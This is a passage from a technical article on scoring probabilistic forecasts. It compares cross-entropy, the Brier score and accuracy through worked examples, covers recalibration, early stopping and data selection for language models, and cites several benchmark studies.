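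If we replace every forecast with the base rate but keep the same groups, the score becomes H(r). The same calculation shows that H(r) equals the average of H(f) plus the average of d(r, f). So the average of H(f) is uncertainty minus resolution, and substituting this into the line above gives the result.

For cross-entropy, the uncertainty is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611. A's calibration error is

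0.7 ln(0.7/0.51) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.49) = 0.074,

and the same formula with 0.99 gives 0.778 for C. D's two groups have divergences of 0.061 and 0.050 from the base rate, which average to a resolution of 0.055.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.611 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.685 |
| B | 0.611 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 |
| C | 0.611 | 0 | 0.778 | 1.389 |
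| D | 0.611 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.555 |

D's row is off by 0.001 because of rounding. Under the Brier score, the uncertainty is 0.21, the calibration error is 0.036 for A and 0.084 for C, and D's resolution is 0.0225.

The same arithmetic for zero-one loss gives an uncertainty of 0.3 and zero for the other two parts for all four forecasters, so accuracy does not distinguish them. D's extra information does not reduce the loss, because "yes" is the better label in both of D's groups.

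The names of the parts vary. Many papers call the calibration error "reliability", so a lower reliability is better. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that resolution is also called sharpness. Uncertainty minus resolution is often called refinement error.

### What recalibration can repair

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that the calibration error equals how much a forecaster could reduce their loss by replacing each reported probability with the best possible substitute. The best substitute for both A's 0.51 and C's 0.99 is 0.70, which gives them the same forecasts as B. This reduces A's loss by 0.074 and C's by 0.778.

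Replacing B's number with another cannot turn B into D, because B reports the same number for all 200 cases and any replacement would apply to all of them. Matching D requires information that separates the 85% cases from the 55% cases. A developer can therefore reduce a model's calibration error by adjusting its output, but needs better inputs or a different model to increase resolution.

### Why calibration alone can't rank forecasters

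B and D are both perfectly calibrated. The event happens in 70% of the cases to which B gives 70%, in 85% of those to which D gives 85%, and in 55% of those to which D gives 55%. Any measure of calibration alone gives both of them a perfect result, although D has the lower cross-entropy and Brier score. (Whether a gap of this size could be luck in 200 cases is a question for a statistical test.)

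Perfect calibration is also easy to achieve, because, as Bröcker points out, a forecaster can just report the base rate every time. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) show in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* how much information such a forecast can lose. In their example, two types of case are equally common, and the event has a probability of 90% in one and 10% in the other. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has an expected Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for one who reports the right probability for each type. The two forecasters' expected cross-entropies are 0.693 and 0.325, respectively.

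Ranking by calibration can even favour the worse forecaster. Suppose someone divides the cases as D does but says 0.90 and 0.50 instead of 0.85 and 0.55. Their forecasts are off by 5 percentage points in both groups, so B ranks higher on calibration. But their cross-entropy is 0.564, which is better than B's 0.611.

For calibrated forecasters like B and D, the choice of strictly proper scoring rule doesn't affect which one scores better. Anyone who has D's forecasts can reproduce B's by ignoring the difference between the groups and forecasting 0.70 throughout, so B's forecasts contain no additional information. Bröcker calls D's forecasts "sufficient" for B's and proves that the sufficient forecast has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score.

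The guarantee does not hold when the better-informed forecaster is miscalibrated. If D said 0.99 instead of 0.85 for the first group, D's cross-entropy would rise to 0.694, much worse than B's. But D's Brier score would be 0.197, still better than B's 0.210.

### What the probabilities are worth to someone who acts

Suppose that in each case the forecaster can buy an $80 ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Buying is profitable on average only if the probability is above 80%. A and B never buy. C always buys, collects $14,000 on tickets that cost $16,000, and loses $2,000. D buys only in the 100 cases with an 85% chance, collects $8,500 on tickets that cost $8,000, and gains $500.

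| Ticket price | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $60 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| $80 | 0 | 0 | −$2,000 | $500 |
| $90 | 0 | 0 | −$4,000 | 0 |

At $50 the four gain the same amount, and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 compares them only at that price. At $60 C does better than A, despite its much worse cross-entropy, because A is too cautious to make a good purchase. A's error matters only at prices between $51 and $70, and C's only between $70 and $99. Someone who knows that the price will always be $60 should therefore prefer C to A, but someone who doesn't know the price has good reason to avoid C, because C's possible losses are much larger than A's missed gains.

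### Splitting the score when every forecast is different

The split is simple for A, B, C and D because they use so few distinct probabilities. But a model usually gives every case a different probability, so each group contains a single case and has an event frequency of 0 or 1. As Lane explains, resolution and uncertainty then cancel out and the calibration error equals the whole score, which makes the split useless.

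The usual remedy is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, but the result can depend heavily on the bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) found that plots of one set of rain forecasts looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. It recommends isotonic regression, which needs no choice of bins. This method sorts the cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher forecast has the lower event frequency. Each case's recalibrated probability is then the event frequency of its merged group. The calibration error is the original score minus the recalibrated one, and the resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated one.

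Dimitriadis and colleagues applied this to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, in the summer of 2016. Three of the four methods they compared had these Brier scores:

| Forecast | Brier score | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather-centre ensemble | 0.266 | 0.244 | 0.044 | 0.066 |
| Past rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.244 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
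| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.056 | 0.017 |

The ensemble, a set of 52 runs of a leading physical weather model, scored worse than someone who always reported that season's rain frequency. But it separated wet days from dry ones better than past frequencies did. Recalibration would have lowered its score to 0.200, better than the 0.212 that past frequencies would have reached, also with recalibration. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because the recalibration used the same 86 days as the scoring.

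### Published examples of equal accuracy

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, built a larger version of the comparison between A, B and C. They drew 5,000 log-odds from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.5, converted each to a probability, and drew an outcome with exactly that probability. They then made two distorted versions of the forecasts, one with all the log-odds halved and one with them doubled. A true probability of 73% becomes 62% in the first and 88% in the second. Neither change moves a forecast across 50% or alters the order of the cases, so accuracy and AUC stay the same.

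| Log-odds | Accuracy | AUC | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Calibration gap, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved (too cautious) | 76.9% | 0.825 | 0.519 | 0.170 | 0.106 |
| Correct | 76.9% | 0.825 | 0.477 | 0.157 | 0.013 |
| Doubled (overconfident) | 76.9% | 0.825 | 0.547 | 0.168 | 0.094 |

The correct probabilities rank first on both scores. The cautious version comes second on cross-entropy, while the overconfident one narrowly takes second on the Brier score. The correct probabilities have a calibration gap above zero only because of chance, and using 20 bins raises it to 0.019. The data are artificial and come from a single random draw, so the sizes of the differences are not typical of real models, as Baygin and colleagues acknowledge.

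Differences on real data can be much larger. *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models* (2026) reports methods that have the same accuracy on bridge inspection records but cross-entropies that differ by an order of magnitude. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a decision tree and a random forest, which averages many trees, sorted 1,728 cars into four classes. The tree had slightly higher accuracy, 91.7% against 90.4%, but much higher cross-entropy, 3.00 against 0.335.

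The tree's cross-entropy of 3.00 is its error rate, 0.083, multiplied by 36.04, which is −ln(2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). Software commonly substitutes 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a probability of zero. The tree therefore almost certainly gave the true class zero probability every time it was wrong, so its actual cross-entropy is infinite and the reported 3.00 depends on the number the software substituted.

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each chosen answer was correct. The event being forecast is therefore that the model's answer is correct, and its base rate is the model's accuracy.

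That makes it important to compare models of similar accuracy. According to *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), a model that always states confidence p and has accuracy a gets a Brier score of p² + a(1 − 2p). Always saying 99% gives a score of 0.294 at 70% accuracy, as it did for C, and a better score of 0.098 at 90% accuracy.

Four of the models were right about 70% of the time. The last column shows the score each would have had by always stating its own accuracy:

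| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |

GPT-5 Nano's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, though it gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, which the benchmark scores as random guesses at 25% confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored as well with 69% confidence in every answer. Its average calibration gap was 0.198, so miscalibration added at least 0.198² = 0.039 to its Brier score. Its resolution must have lowered the score by about as much as miscalibration raised it.

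ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, 0.1875, which is the expected score of someone who guesses at random and says 25% each time. They report that five models did worse than this. But a random guesser is right only 25% of the time, which makes the guesser's results easier to predict than those of a model that is right 70% of the time. B would fail to beat this baseline too, with a Brier score of 0.210 and perfect calibration. Claude Opus 4.1 also fell short of it, at 0.191, although a constant forecast at its accuracy of 67.3% would have scored 0.220.

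## Choosing a model by cross-entropy

B and D had identical accuracy on the same 200 cases, but D's average cross-entropy was 0.055 lower. Someone choosing between them needs to know whether D's cross-entropy would also be lower on new cases. The following procedure tests this and works for any set of models that give probabilities for the same events.

1. Set aside cases that played no part in training or tuning the models, and divide them into a calibration set and a test set.
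2. Compute each model's loss on every test case. Keep the whole list of losses as well as the average.
3. Do the same for a forecaster who always reports the base rate found in the training data.
4. For each pair of models, subtract one model's loss from the other's, case by case. Take the mean of these differences and its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by √n.
5. Recalibrate each model on the calibration set.
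6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the test set with the recalibrated probabilities.

Someone who will use a model unchanged should choose by step 4, while someone who can adjust its probabilities first should choose by step 6. The two steps can lead to different choices.

The test cases should resemble the ones the chosen model will face, including in how often the event happens. In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, Frank Harrell criticises discarding cases with the more common outcome until both outcomes are equally frequent. Suppose an event happens 2% of the time. A model that learned only the base rate from balanced data would always report 50%. Its cross-entropy on realistic cases would be 0.693, compared with 0.098 for a model that always reports 2%. But 50% would look like the better forecast on a test set balanced the same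 way.

### Comparing with the base rate

A cross-entropy of 0.05 sounds excellent next to B's 0.611. But if the event happens in 1% of cases, someone who always says 1% scores 0.056, so the model has hardly improved on knowing the base rate. Flores and colleagues suggest expressing log loss as a skill score:

skill = 1 − cross-entropy / H(r),

where H(r) is the cross-entropy of the base-rate forecast. Perfect forecasts get 1, the base rate gets 0, and anything worse than the base rate is negative. The model with 0.05 gets 11%. D gets 9%, B gets 0 and C, with its constant 99%, gets −127%. Every model on the same test set has the same denominator, so the conversion doesn't change their order. It also helps when averaging over several datasets. Berta and colleagues divide each dataset's loss by that of the best constant forecast in one of their comparisons, because otherwise datasets with many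 classes would dominate the average.

Accuracy also needs to be compared with the score from always predicting the most common outcome. Harrell mentions an analysis with an accuracy of 0.97 on data where the event happened 98% of the time, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have done better.

### D against B, case by case

D and B produce only four different pairs of losses:

| Cases | D's forecast | Event? | B's loss | D's loss | B minus D |
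|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.85 | yes | 0.357 | 0.163 | 0.194 |
| 15 | 0.85 | no | 1.204 | 1.897 | −0.693 |
| 55 | 0.55 | yes | 0.357 | 0.598 | −0.241 |
| 45 | 0.55 | no | 1.204 | 0.799 | 0.405 |

D does better in 130 cases and worse in 70. The 200 differences have a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.320, so the standard error is 0.320/√200 = 0.023. The mean is 2.4 standard errors above zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.011 to 0.100. D is probably the better forecaster, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

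Taking the differences case by case reduces the standard error of the gap. Most of the variation in each forecaster's losses comes from whether the event happened, which affects both forecasters in the same direction, so subtraction removes much of it. If B and D had forecast two separate sets of 200 cases, the standard error would have been 0.043, and a lead of 0.055 would have been unremarkable.

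For accuracy, all 200 differences are exactly zero, and a million more cases of the same kind would leave the two forecasters tied.

The standard error assumes independent cases. If a test set contains several scans from each patient, it's safer to average the differences within each patient first and treat patients as the units. Choosing the best of many candidates also tends to make its validation score too optimistic. If 30 candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the best would look about two standard errors better than the average by chance. The final estimate should therefore come from new cases. Berta and colleagues, for example, tried 30 random settings for each model on each split of their tabular datasets, kept the one with the best validation score, and reserved a further 20% of the data for the final estimate.

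If one model reports the true probability q and the other is off by a small amount δ, the average difference in loss is about δ²/[2q(1 − q)]. The variance of the differences is about twice that, δ²/[q(1 − q)]. As a rough rule, the number of test cases n must therefore be about 8/g for an expected lead of size g to equal two standard errors. A lead of 0.055 needs about 145 cases, and a lead of 0.01 needs about 800. These numbers are best treated as minimums, because the differences usually vary more when neither model is close to the truth.

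### Why a lower cross-entropy means better probabilities

When models are tested on the same cases, their expected cross-entropies can differ only because their average Kullback–Leibler divergences from the true probabilities differ. The 0.055 difference therefore estimates how much closer D's forecasts are than B's to the true probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, even though those probabilities are unknown. A difference in accuracy reflects only a difference in the number of wrong labels.

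Cross-entropy is the average negative log-likelihood, so if the cases are independent, a difference in total loss converts into a ratio of probabilities. D's total is 11.09 lower than B's, so D gave these 200 outcomes e^11.09, or about 65,000, times the probability that B gave them. This ratio describes only these 200 outcomes, and on another 200 it could easily be thousands of times larger or smaller. The difference of 2.4 standard errors takes that variation into account. Statisticians usually fit models by maximising the likelihood, so choosing by cross-entropy applies the same criterion to new cases. This is partly why Harrell calls the logarithmic score "in a sense the gold standard", though he more often uses the Brier score because it is easier to interpret.

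The most practical advantage of cross-entropy is that it uses every case on which two models report different probabilities, while accuracy uses only the cases on which their labels differ. Suppose two groups are equally common and the event has a probability of 0.70 in one and 0.45 in the other. One model reports these probabilities, and another assigns 0.575 to every case. The first has the higher expected accuracy, 62.5% against 57.5%, because it labels the second group "no". The gap in accuracy reaches two standard errors with about 800 cases, and the gap in cross-entropy with about 240. Accuracy needs more cases because both models label the first group "yes", so only the second group affects the comparison, and its outcomes are close to coin tosses.

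### Harrell's simulation

Harrell simulated 400 people, 57% of whom had the event. The true log-odds were

0.04 × (age − 50) + 0.75 for men,

0.04 × (age − 50) for women.

At age 50 the probability is 50% for a woman and 68% for a man, so sex has a large effect. Harrell fitted four logistic regressions, using age alone, sex alone, both, and neither. He labelled people "yes" if their predicted probability exceeded 0.5.

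The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is 2n times the fall in average cross-entropy on the fitting data, indicated that both age and sex were important. AUC led to the same conclusion. But accuracy was highest for the model with age alone, so anyone selecting predictors by accuracy would have dropped sex. The model with no predictors classified everyone as "yes" and was right 57.3% of the time, only slightly less often than the model with sex alone.

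The formula suggests why this happened. With the true log-odds, a woman's probability reaches 50% at age 50 and a man's at about 31. A model that ignores sex has to use one cutoff age for both, which would be about 41 if men and women were equally common. The two models therefore give different labels only to men between 31 and 41 and women between 41 and 50. Everyone in those groups has a true probability between 41% and 59%, so a few chance outcomes are enough to make the model with both predictors look worse. At age 60, a man's true probability is 76% and a woman's is 60%, while a model with age alone would give both about 68%. Cross-entropy penalizes that error, but accuracy doesn't, because all three probabilities lead to a "yes".

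The simulation is evidence that accuracy is a noisy criterion for choosing predictors. Harrell uses it to argue that accuracy favors the wrong predictors, as it did in this single sample of 400. That can't happen in the long run, because accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is proper and no model can beat the true probabilities on it. The noise is still a serious fault, since people who choose predictors usually have only one sample.

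### When the better model loses

Cross-entropy can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a fifth forecaster, E, predicts the same 200 cases and always gives 0.99 either to the event or to its absence. E is right in 160 of them. E's cross-entropy is

0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 4.605 = 0.929,

much worse than B's 0.611, although B is right only 70% of the time and can't tell one case from another. If someone replaces E's 99% with 80%, the result is

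0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500,

and E wins comfortably. B's probabilities were already calibrated, so they stay as they were.

The usual way to make this adjustment is temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a model's log-odds by one positive number, chosen to minimise the loss on the calibration set. For E the number is 0.30, the ratio of the log-odds of 80% (1.39) to those of 99% (4.60). With several classes, the method multiplies the logarithms of the class probabilities by the number, then converts them back to probabilities that add up to 1. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

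The adjustment needs its own cases because fitting it is a form of training. If m calibration cases are used to estimate a single frequency q, the squared error of the estimate averages q(1 − q)/m. Substituting this into the approximation for the divergence gives an expected extra loss of about 1/(2m) per future case. With 100 calibration cases that is 0.005, much less than the 0.429 by which the adjustment reduces E's loss. Fitting the adjustment on the test cases would hide this extra loss and make the model look slightly better than it is.

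Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling because it can learn any increasing adjustment, but it may report a probability of exactly zero and so risk an infinite loss. Berta and colleagues prevented this by mixing the adjusted forecast with a small share of equal probabilities for all classes. Even so, isotonic regression did considerably worse than their temperature scaling when they applied both to boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees.

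If users will see E's forecasts of "99%" and believe them, the relevant cross-entropy is 0.929, and B gives better probabilities because E is overconfident. If a developer can rescale the forecasts first, the relevant figure is 0.500, and rejecting E would discard information that no adjustment could give to B.

### Why validation loss can rise while accuracy improves

The same conflict arises within a single training run when developers use early stopping, which means keeping the saved version with the lowest loss on validation data. They often save one version per epoch, or pass through the training data. Suppose an early version gives 90% to its chosen class and is right 90% of the time, while a later one gives 99% and is right 92% of the time. With two classes, the scores are:

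| Version | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: says 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Late: says 99% | 92% | 0.378 | 0.279 |

The later version separates the classes better, but its confidence has grown more than its accuracy. It gets eight answers in every hundred wrong, each with a loss of 4.605, and these losses more than cancel the gain from the extra correct answers. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would keep the early version, although the later one has higher accuracy and, after recalibration, lower cross-entropy.

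This pattern became widely known in 2017. According to Berta and colleagues, Guo and others observed that the deep networks of that time were more overconfident than earlier ones, and that log loss tended to start overfitting before accuracy did. Guo and others also introduced temperature scaling. Later research found that large models that see each training example only once are often well calibrated without any adjustment. But Berta and colleagues cite several recent studies in which fine-tuning, which usually goes through a smaller dataset repeatedly, damaged such models' calibration.

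Berta and colleagues explain the conflict with a simple mathematical model. Two classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and a linear classifier turns a weighted sum of the inputs into log-odds. The direction of the weights determines how well the classifier separates the classes, and their length determines how confident it is. Doubling all the weights doubles every log-odds but changes no predicted label. Calibration is perfect at exactly one length, and nothing in training guarantees that the classifier has reached it when the direction is best. Berta and colleagues also studied logistic regression with a penalty on the length of the weights, in the limit of many inputs and many cases. The penalty that gave the best calibration was different from the one that gave the best separation. Choosing by raw loss therefore leads to a compromise between the two, even though temperature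 scaling could correct the length afterwards with almost no extra computation.

Their remedy is to apply temperature scaling after every epoch and keep the version with the lowest validation loss after scaling. They tested it with two image-recognition networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet, training each one ten times on each dataset for 300 epochs. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Whatever the stopping rule, the researchers applied temperature scaling to the version it chose. The table gives cross-entropy on test data, with accuracy in brackets:

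| Network and dataset | Stop by raw cross-entropy | Stop by accuracy | Stop by rescaled cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 (94.6%) | 0.155 (95.1%) | 0.154 (95.1%) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 (73.2%) | 1.001 (73.1%) | 0.983 (73.0%) |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 (96.9%) | 0.124 (96.9%) | 0.119 (97.0%) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 (95.9%) | 0.122 (96.4%) | 0.120 (96.3%) |
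| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 (78.4%) | 0.791 (78.6%) | 0.771 (78.5%) |

Rescaled cross-entropy gives the lowest loss in every row, though only the CIFAR-100 improvements over raw cross-entropy are clearly larger than the variation between runs. In four of the five rows, stopping by accuracy gives a lower final cross-entropy than stopping by cross-entropy. Accuracy doesn't depend on confidence, so growing overconfidence doesn't affect it.

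That advantage didn't hold for tables of mixed numerical and categorical data. Berta and colleagues ran three kinds of model on 196 such datasets and focused on the 65 with at least 10,000 cases. Stopping by accuracy often gave a poor cross-entropy there, even after temperature scaling, while the rescaled rule helped on most datasets. On small or easy datasets, the results were noisier and the benefit less clear. The rescaled rule seems the best default of the three. It also doesn't worsen calibration to get more correct labels, unlike the penalised scores that Ahmadian and colleagues used to choose between saved versions.

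### When no candidate can represent the truth

Misspecification, like overconfidence, can cause the model with the best cross-entropy to have worse accuracy than another model. A model is misspecified if none of its possible settings gives the true probabilities. Minimising cross-entropy then finds the setting with the smallest average divergence from the true probabilities, but that setting may give some cases a probability on the wrong side of 0.5.

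Suppose patients are equally divided between a low, a medium and a high dose of a drug, and a side effect has true probabilities of 6%, 56% and 65%. The model is a logistic regression in which each step up in dose must add the same amount to the log-odds. The true probabilities don't follow this pattern, because the first step is much larger than the second. The table compares the model with the lowest expected cross-entropy and another of the same form, with all its log-odds 0.5 higher:

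| | True probability | Lowest cross-entropy | Log-odds raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| Medium dose | 56% | 40% | 52% |
| High dose | 65% | 73% | 82% |
| Expected cross-entropy | 0.520 | 0.554 | 0.577 |
| Expected accuracy | 71.7% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The first model is closer to the truth overall but mislabels the medium dose, while the second gets every label right despite exaggerating all the risks except the medium one. Unlimited data wouldn't change this, since the figures are already expected values.

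Temperature scaling can't help, because it never moves a probability across 0.5. Isotonic regression could, because the first model puts the three doses in the right order and isotonic regression can make any increasing adjustment. But no recalibration can separate groups that a model gives the same probability. A better remedy is a model that can fit the pattern, such as one with a separate probability for each dose. It would have both the lowest cross-entropy and the highest accuracy in the table.

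### Choosing training data for language models

Developers of language models can't afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset, so they train small models, compare them on benchmarks and hope that the ranking holds for large ones. Two studies from 2025 tested whether likelihood or accuracy is the better guide. Their main measure is "decision accuracy", the share of all pairs of datasets in which the same dataset does better for both small and large models, which would be 50% by guessing.

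In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. They tried to predict from smaller models which of two datasets would produce the more accurate billion-parameter model, mainly on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. For the smaller models, the average probability of the correct answer text predicted the better dataset at least as well as accuracy did in most cases, and better on five of the ten benchmarks. This kind of measure gave the right choice more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the computation needed for the large models.

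The gains were largest on tasks where small models hardly ever succeed. On two programming benchmarks, decisions based on accuracy were close to guesses, while decisions based on the probability of the correct answer were about 80% right. A model too weak to write a working program can still assign a higher or lower probability to the correct one. When the computation for the small models was within a factor of ten of the target's, accuracy tended to be the better basis for decisions.

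These results are weaker evidence for cross-entropy than they may seem. Magnusson and colleagues averaged the probabilities without taking logarithms, which gives an improper score for forecasts. They also tried rescaling the probabilities of the answer options to add up to 1, which turns them into an ordinary multiple-choice forecast. On the five benchmarks where the unscaled probabilities helped, the rescaled ones behaved much like accuracy. The small models benefited from a measure of how likely the answer was as a piece of text, not from a measure of how well they forecast which option was right.

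Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, did use the logarithm. Their measure, bits per byte, is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. They compared it with each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy or the share of programs that pass their tests, on 30 benchmarks. For each one they computed a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models, and the noise is how much one model's score fluctuates over the last few saved versions of a training run, both relative to the average score. Some of their results were:

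| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
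| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The decisions use models with 150 million parameters to predict how models with 1 billion parameters will rank. Using bits per byte improved these decisions on 90% of the benchmarks. It also reduced the error in predicting the score of a 13-billion-parameter model on 73% of the benchmarks, but increased it substantially on some others. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

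Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy by ranking the small and large models on the same measure, so switching to bits per byte changes the target as well as the predictor. The 90% decision accuracy for Minerva MATH therefore means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. It doesn't show that the chosen dataset produces a model that solves more problems. Magnusson and colleagues kept accuracy as the target, and likelihood then did hardly better than guessing on two mathematics benchmarks. When they made likelihood the target too, decision accuracy rose above 80%.

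The studies also aren't independent, since they share several authors and Heineman and colleagues reused the *DataDecide* models. They are good evidence for using likelihood when small models score near chance, especially on programming tasks. Once models are good enough for their accuracies to differ by more than noise, a developer who cares about correct answers should check accuracy directly.

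### What researchers report

Published comparisons rarely include cross-entropy, as the survey of 2024 conference papers by Flores and colleagues showed. Besides ICML and FAccT, it covered CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health. The shares of papers with yes-or-no classifiers that used each metric were:

| Metric | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
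| AUC | not the most common | not the most common | 78.8% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

Health researchers have different habits, but AUC doesn't measure calibration either, so a reader of the typical CHIL paper still can't tell whether the outcome occurs in about 20% of patients given a 20% risk.

The figures for accuracy and AUC are probably about right. A small language model read all the papers, a larger one rechecked those the small model had flagged as containing yes-or-no classifiers, and the researchers looked at a handful themselves. The low figures for proper scoring rules are less certain. The researchers' printed instructions allowed the small model to list cross-entropy and mean squared error in its summary but not the Brier score, so it may have entered some Brier scores under mean squared error or left them out.

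Flores and colleagues point out that researchers often train with log loss but then select the final model by a metric with a fixed threshold. They could easily compute the losses needed for a paired comparison from the probabilities they already have. Readers usually can't, because accuracy and AUC figures in a results table don't show the probability given to each case. If researchers published those probabilities with the outcomes, anyone could run the comparison or try a different scoring rule or threshold.

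## Choosing between cross-entropy, the Brier score and restricted versions

Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both strictly proper, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%. One forecaster always says 1% and another always says 25%:

| | Says 1% | Says 25% | Says 10% (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy | 0.470 | 0.398 | 0.325 |
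| Expected Brier score | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.090 |

The forecaster who says 25% has the better expected cross-entropy, but the one who says 1% has the better expected Brier score. More data wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because these are already expected values. Strict propriety guarantees only that the honest forecast has the best expected score.

For a yes-or-no event, the expected Brier score ranks forecasts by their distance in percentage points from the true probability, as Machete shows. If the true probability is 10%, a forecast of 1% is 9 points too low and a forecast of 25% is 15 points too high, so 1% gets the better expected Brier score. Cross-entropy is more sensitive to ratios when probabilities are small, so it favors 25%, which is too high by a factor of 2.5, over 1%, which is too low by a factor of ten.

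Which forecaster is more useful depends on the decision. Suppose the true risk is 10%. If a precaution costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking, but only the forecaster who says 25% would lead someone to take it. If it costs 20% of the loss, it isn't worth taking, and the forecaster who says 1% gives the better advice. The 1% forecast leads to the wrong decision at cost ratios between 1% and 10%, and the 25% forecast does so between 10% and 25%. The Brier score gives equal weight to every cost ratio, whereas cross-entropy gives more weight to those in the lower range than to those in the upper one.

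Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, discusses almost the same case, with forecasts of 0% and 25%. The Brier score favours 0%, though many people would think 25% the better forecast. *The problem with the Brier score* recommends that meteorologists stop using the score because it contradicts intuition in simple cases, and claims to reach this conclusion "independently of any detailed analysis of the preferences of the user". But in the example above, the user's costs determine which forecast is better, so intuition alone can't show that the Brier score is wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel see no way to avoid such disagreements and advise choosing the rule to suit the application.

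### Rare and grave events

Cross-entropy is usually the better choice when an event is rare and missing it would be disastrous. Suppose the true probability of a dam failure is 0.1%. One engineer says 0.001%, which is a hundred times too low, and another says 0.3%, which is three times too high. Compared with an honest forecast, their expected scores are worse by these amounts:

| | Says 0.001% | Says 0.3% |
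|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0036 | 0.0009 |
| Brier score | 0.000001 | 0.000004 |

The engineer who considers a failure almost impossible gets the better Brier score. A repair that costs 0.05% of the damage a failure would do is worth making, but anyone who believed that engineer would skip it.

Cross-entropy needs a lot of data to show this difference reliably. The gap between the two engineers' scores reaches two standard errors only with about 18,000 independent cases, including about 18 failures, and few dam engineers will ever have that many cases.

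### When a certain forecast fails

The same sensitivity to small probabilities makes cross-entropy infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens. One such mistake makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the same mistake is 1, which adds 0.01 to the average over 100 forecasts.

Whether an infinite loss is reasonable depends on why the forecast was zero. An engineer who wrongly says that a failure is impossible has made a very serious mistake. But people also write 0% when they mean "very unlikely", and software may round a small number down to zero. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of forecasters' written reasoning, used the Brier score because forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 were "not uncommon" in its data and a logarithmic score would have required changing them.

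The usual change is clipping, which replaces any probability below a small limit ε with ε and any probability above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. The choice of ε can determine which forecaster wins. Suppose one forecaster always claims certainty and is right 98% of the time. Another always says 90% and is right 90% of the time, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.325 whatever the limit:

| Limit ε | Cross-entropy of the certain forecaster |
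|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.102 |
| 0.000001 | 0.276 |
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.721 |
| none | infinite |

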